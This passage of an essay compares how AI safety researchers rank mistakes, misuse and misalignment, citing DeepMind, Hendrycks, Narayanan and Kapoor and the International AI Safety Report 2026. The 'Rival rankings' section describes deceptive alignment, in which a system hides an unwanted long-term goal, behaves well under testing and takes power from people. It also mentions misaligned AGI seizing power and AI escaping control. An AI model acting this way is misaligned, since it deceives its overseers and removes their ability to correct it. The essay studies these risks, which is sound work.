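Staged release works best for faults that turn up at random. Suppose a fault appears on one day in 1,000. If it strikes each copy independently, ten copies running for 100 days have about a 63 percent chance of revealing it. If it appears only in a heat wave that affects every copy at once, ten copies reveal no more than one would, and the chance is about 10 percent. A staged release can improve its chance of finding such shared blind spots only by running longer.

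That supports Hendrycks and colleagues' case for slow rollouts. They cite Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the widely used security software OpenSSL that went unnoticed for years. But a company racing its competitors will be very reluctant to wait.

### Rival rankings

Those who fear misalignment most argue that a misaligned system resists correction. A mistaken agent has no reason to hide its error, and it will usually stop when someone supplies the missing fact. Shah and colleagues worry most about what they call deceptive alignment, in which a system pursues a long-term goal that it knows its developers don't want, and deliberately takes power away from people to achieve it. Such a system would behave well in tests and wait for a better opportunity. But the chance to correct a mistake helps little if the first error is irreversible.

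Their claim that mistakes are significantly less likely than misalignment to cause severe harm is less secure than it sounds, because it compares two very uncertain risks. They think deceptive alignment requires three things. Training has to reward some unwanted behaviour, which they call very common. The system has to be able to plan, which they consider very likely as capabilities grow. And it has to turn what it learned into an undesirable long-term goal, which they rate anywhere from very unlikely to plausible. Misalignment in their sense is broader than this, but many of the other examples, such as flattery and biased loan decisions, would rarely cause severe harm.

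Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, consider misuse comparably grave to misalignment. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that surpasses people at virtually every intellectual task. A misaligned AGI may seize power, because power helps with almost any goal. An aligned AGI does what its controllers want, so they could use it to dominate everyone else. Many current alignment techniques plausibly make that misuse easier, so reducing the risk of misalignment can increase the risk of misuse.

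Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't treat mistakes as a third danger, but their argument is compatible with doing so, because they warn that an aligned system would also pursue "thoughtless" goals. A well-meaning government could give such a system an order based on a false belief, and the system would carry it out with great skill.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, worry less about accidents. They compare accidents from well-meaning uses of AI with those in nuclear power, which affected people nearby and caused a strong public backlash in many countries, so no arms race developed. According to Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of their essay of that name, they want people to treat AI safety like cybersecurity, continually finding and fixing specific weaknesses. They also note that safety works differently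 in different industries. Their optimism seems reasonable for self-driving cars, since everyone can see a crash and knows whom to blame, but it fits poorly for products like CFCs, because the harm was invisible and came from everywhere.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan in effect give a good reason to worry more about misuse than accidents. Organisations adopt new technology slowly, but attackers don't have to wait for them. A hospital may test a model for a year before relying on it, while a criminal can use it on the day of its release. This gap shrinks when organisations hurry, as the owners of coding agents often have. Kapoor and Narayanan's main remedy is resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm, which also helps against mistakes. A hospital that can keep working without its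 computers is better prepared for both a hacker and a faulty agent.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to *AI as Normal Technology*, rejects the view that control can make AI safe without alignment. If the reply is right, even excellent industrial safety would leave the larger danger of misalignment.

Hendrycks and colleagues give accidents more prominence, naming organisational accidents as one of four main sources of catastrophe, alongside malicious use, competition between developers and AI systems that escape control. They argue that organisations doing dangerous work have accidents even without an enemy or a rival, and that AI is less reliable and less well understood than a nuclear reactor. Like Perrow, they think some accidents are unavoidable, so they want organisations to focus on keeping accidents from becoming catastrophes. They don't rank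 the four sources, however, so their list does not directly contradict DeepMind's judgement.

Sample (2026), in *AI race 'raises risk of tech Hindenburg disaster'*, reports a warning from Michael Wooldridge, a professor of AI at the University of Oxford, that commercial pressure is leading companies to release products before they fully understand the flaws. Wooldridge called a disaster like that of the *Hindenburg*, the German airship that burned in 1937, "very plausible", according to The Guardian's *Warning AI race to market raises risk of Hindenburg-style disaster* (2026). His examples include a deadly software update for self-driving cars, which would be an accident and possibly an AI mistake, and a hack that uses AI, which would be misuse. His prediction is about the effects of competition, and it doesn't settle whether mistakes or misuse is the greater danger.

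The *International AI Safety Report 2026* does not rank mistakes against misuse or misalignment. It groups reliability failures and loss of control under "malfunctions", and treats malicious use and risks to society as a whole as separate categories. It says that experts disagree greatly about how likely loss of control is, and that misalignment makes it more likely.

### Facts, definitions and thresholds

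Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to compare the arguments of optimists and pessimists about AI on a popular podcast. Of the basic disagreements about existential risk, 40.1 percent were about what causes what, 25.7 percent about forecasts, 19.0 percent about present facts, 11.1 percent about values, and the remaining 4 percent or so about definitions. The guests were not a representative group, and Koçak and colleagues did not study mistakes separately.

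Several disputes about mistakes are also about causes and forecasts. Researchers could put many copies of a model in the same unusual conditions to test whether they fail together. They could also track whether the number of harmful failures rises as models improve. Whether competition will weaken safeguards is harder to test, because it depends on what companies and governments decide.

Definitions probably matter more here than in the podcast debates, because each group sorts the same events differently. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of OpenAI researchers who accidentally reversed the sign of a reward while tidying their code. Overnight, the model they were training to be helpful learned to write hateful and sexually explicit text. The table compares how three of the schemes would probably classify this and two invented cases:

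| Event | Shah and colleagues | Hendrycks and colleagues | *International AI Safety Report 2026* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers reverse a reward by accident | Misalignment, because the cause lies in training | Organisational accident | Malfunction |
| A grid agent burns out a line because nobody told it about a fault | Mistake | Organisational accident | Malfunction |
| Criminals steal a model and attack someone with it | Misuse | Organisational risk for the theft, malicious use for the attack | Malicious use |

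DeepMind counts errors from training as misalignment and slow-building harm as structural, which leaves relatively little in the category of mistakes. Mistakes look less dangerous in that paper partly because DeepMind puts several kinds of honest error in other categories.

The threshold for severe harm explains much of the remaining disagreement. The *Hindenburg* fire killed 36 people and helped to end passenger travel by airship, which is the kind of effect Wooldridge has in mind. But it did not significantly damage humanity, so it would fall far below DeepMind's threshold, as would Three Mile Island and the strike on the school in Minab. Mistakes could therefore cause most of the everyday harm from AI even if misuse and misalignment are more likely to cause a global catastrophe.

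Even a correct ranking of the dangers is not enough to decide where to work, because the choice also depends on how much the work would reduce each risk. Suppose misalignment has a 5 percent chance of causing severe harm and mistakes have a 1 percent chance. A year of research that cut the first risk by a hundredth would lower it by 0.05 percentage points. A year spent on shields and backups that cut the second by a tenth would lower it by 0.1 percentage points. These figures are invented, but Shah and colleagues say that ordinary safety practice can reduce mistakes further, while they call misalignment an open problem. They leave mistakes aside partly because many people are already making AI more capable, but that reason is weaker when an agent errs because nobody gave it a fact it needed.
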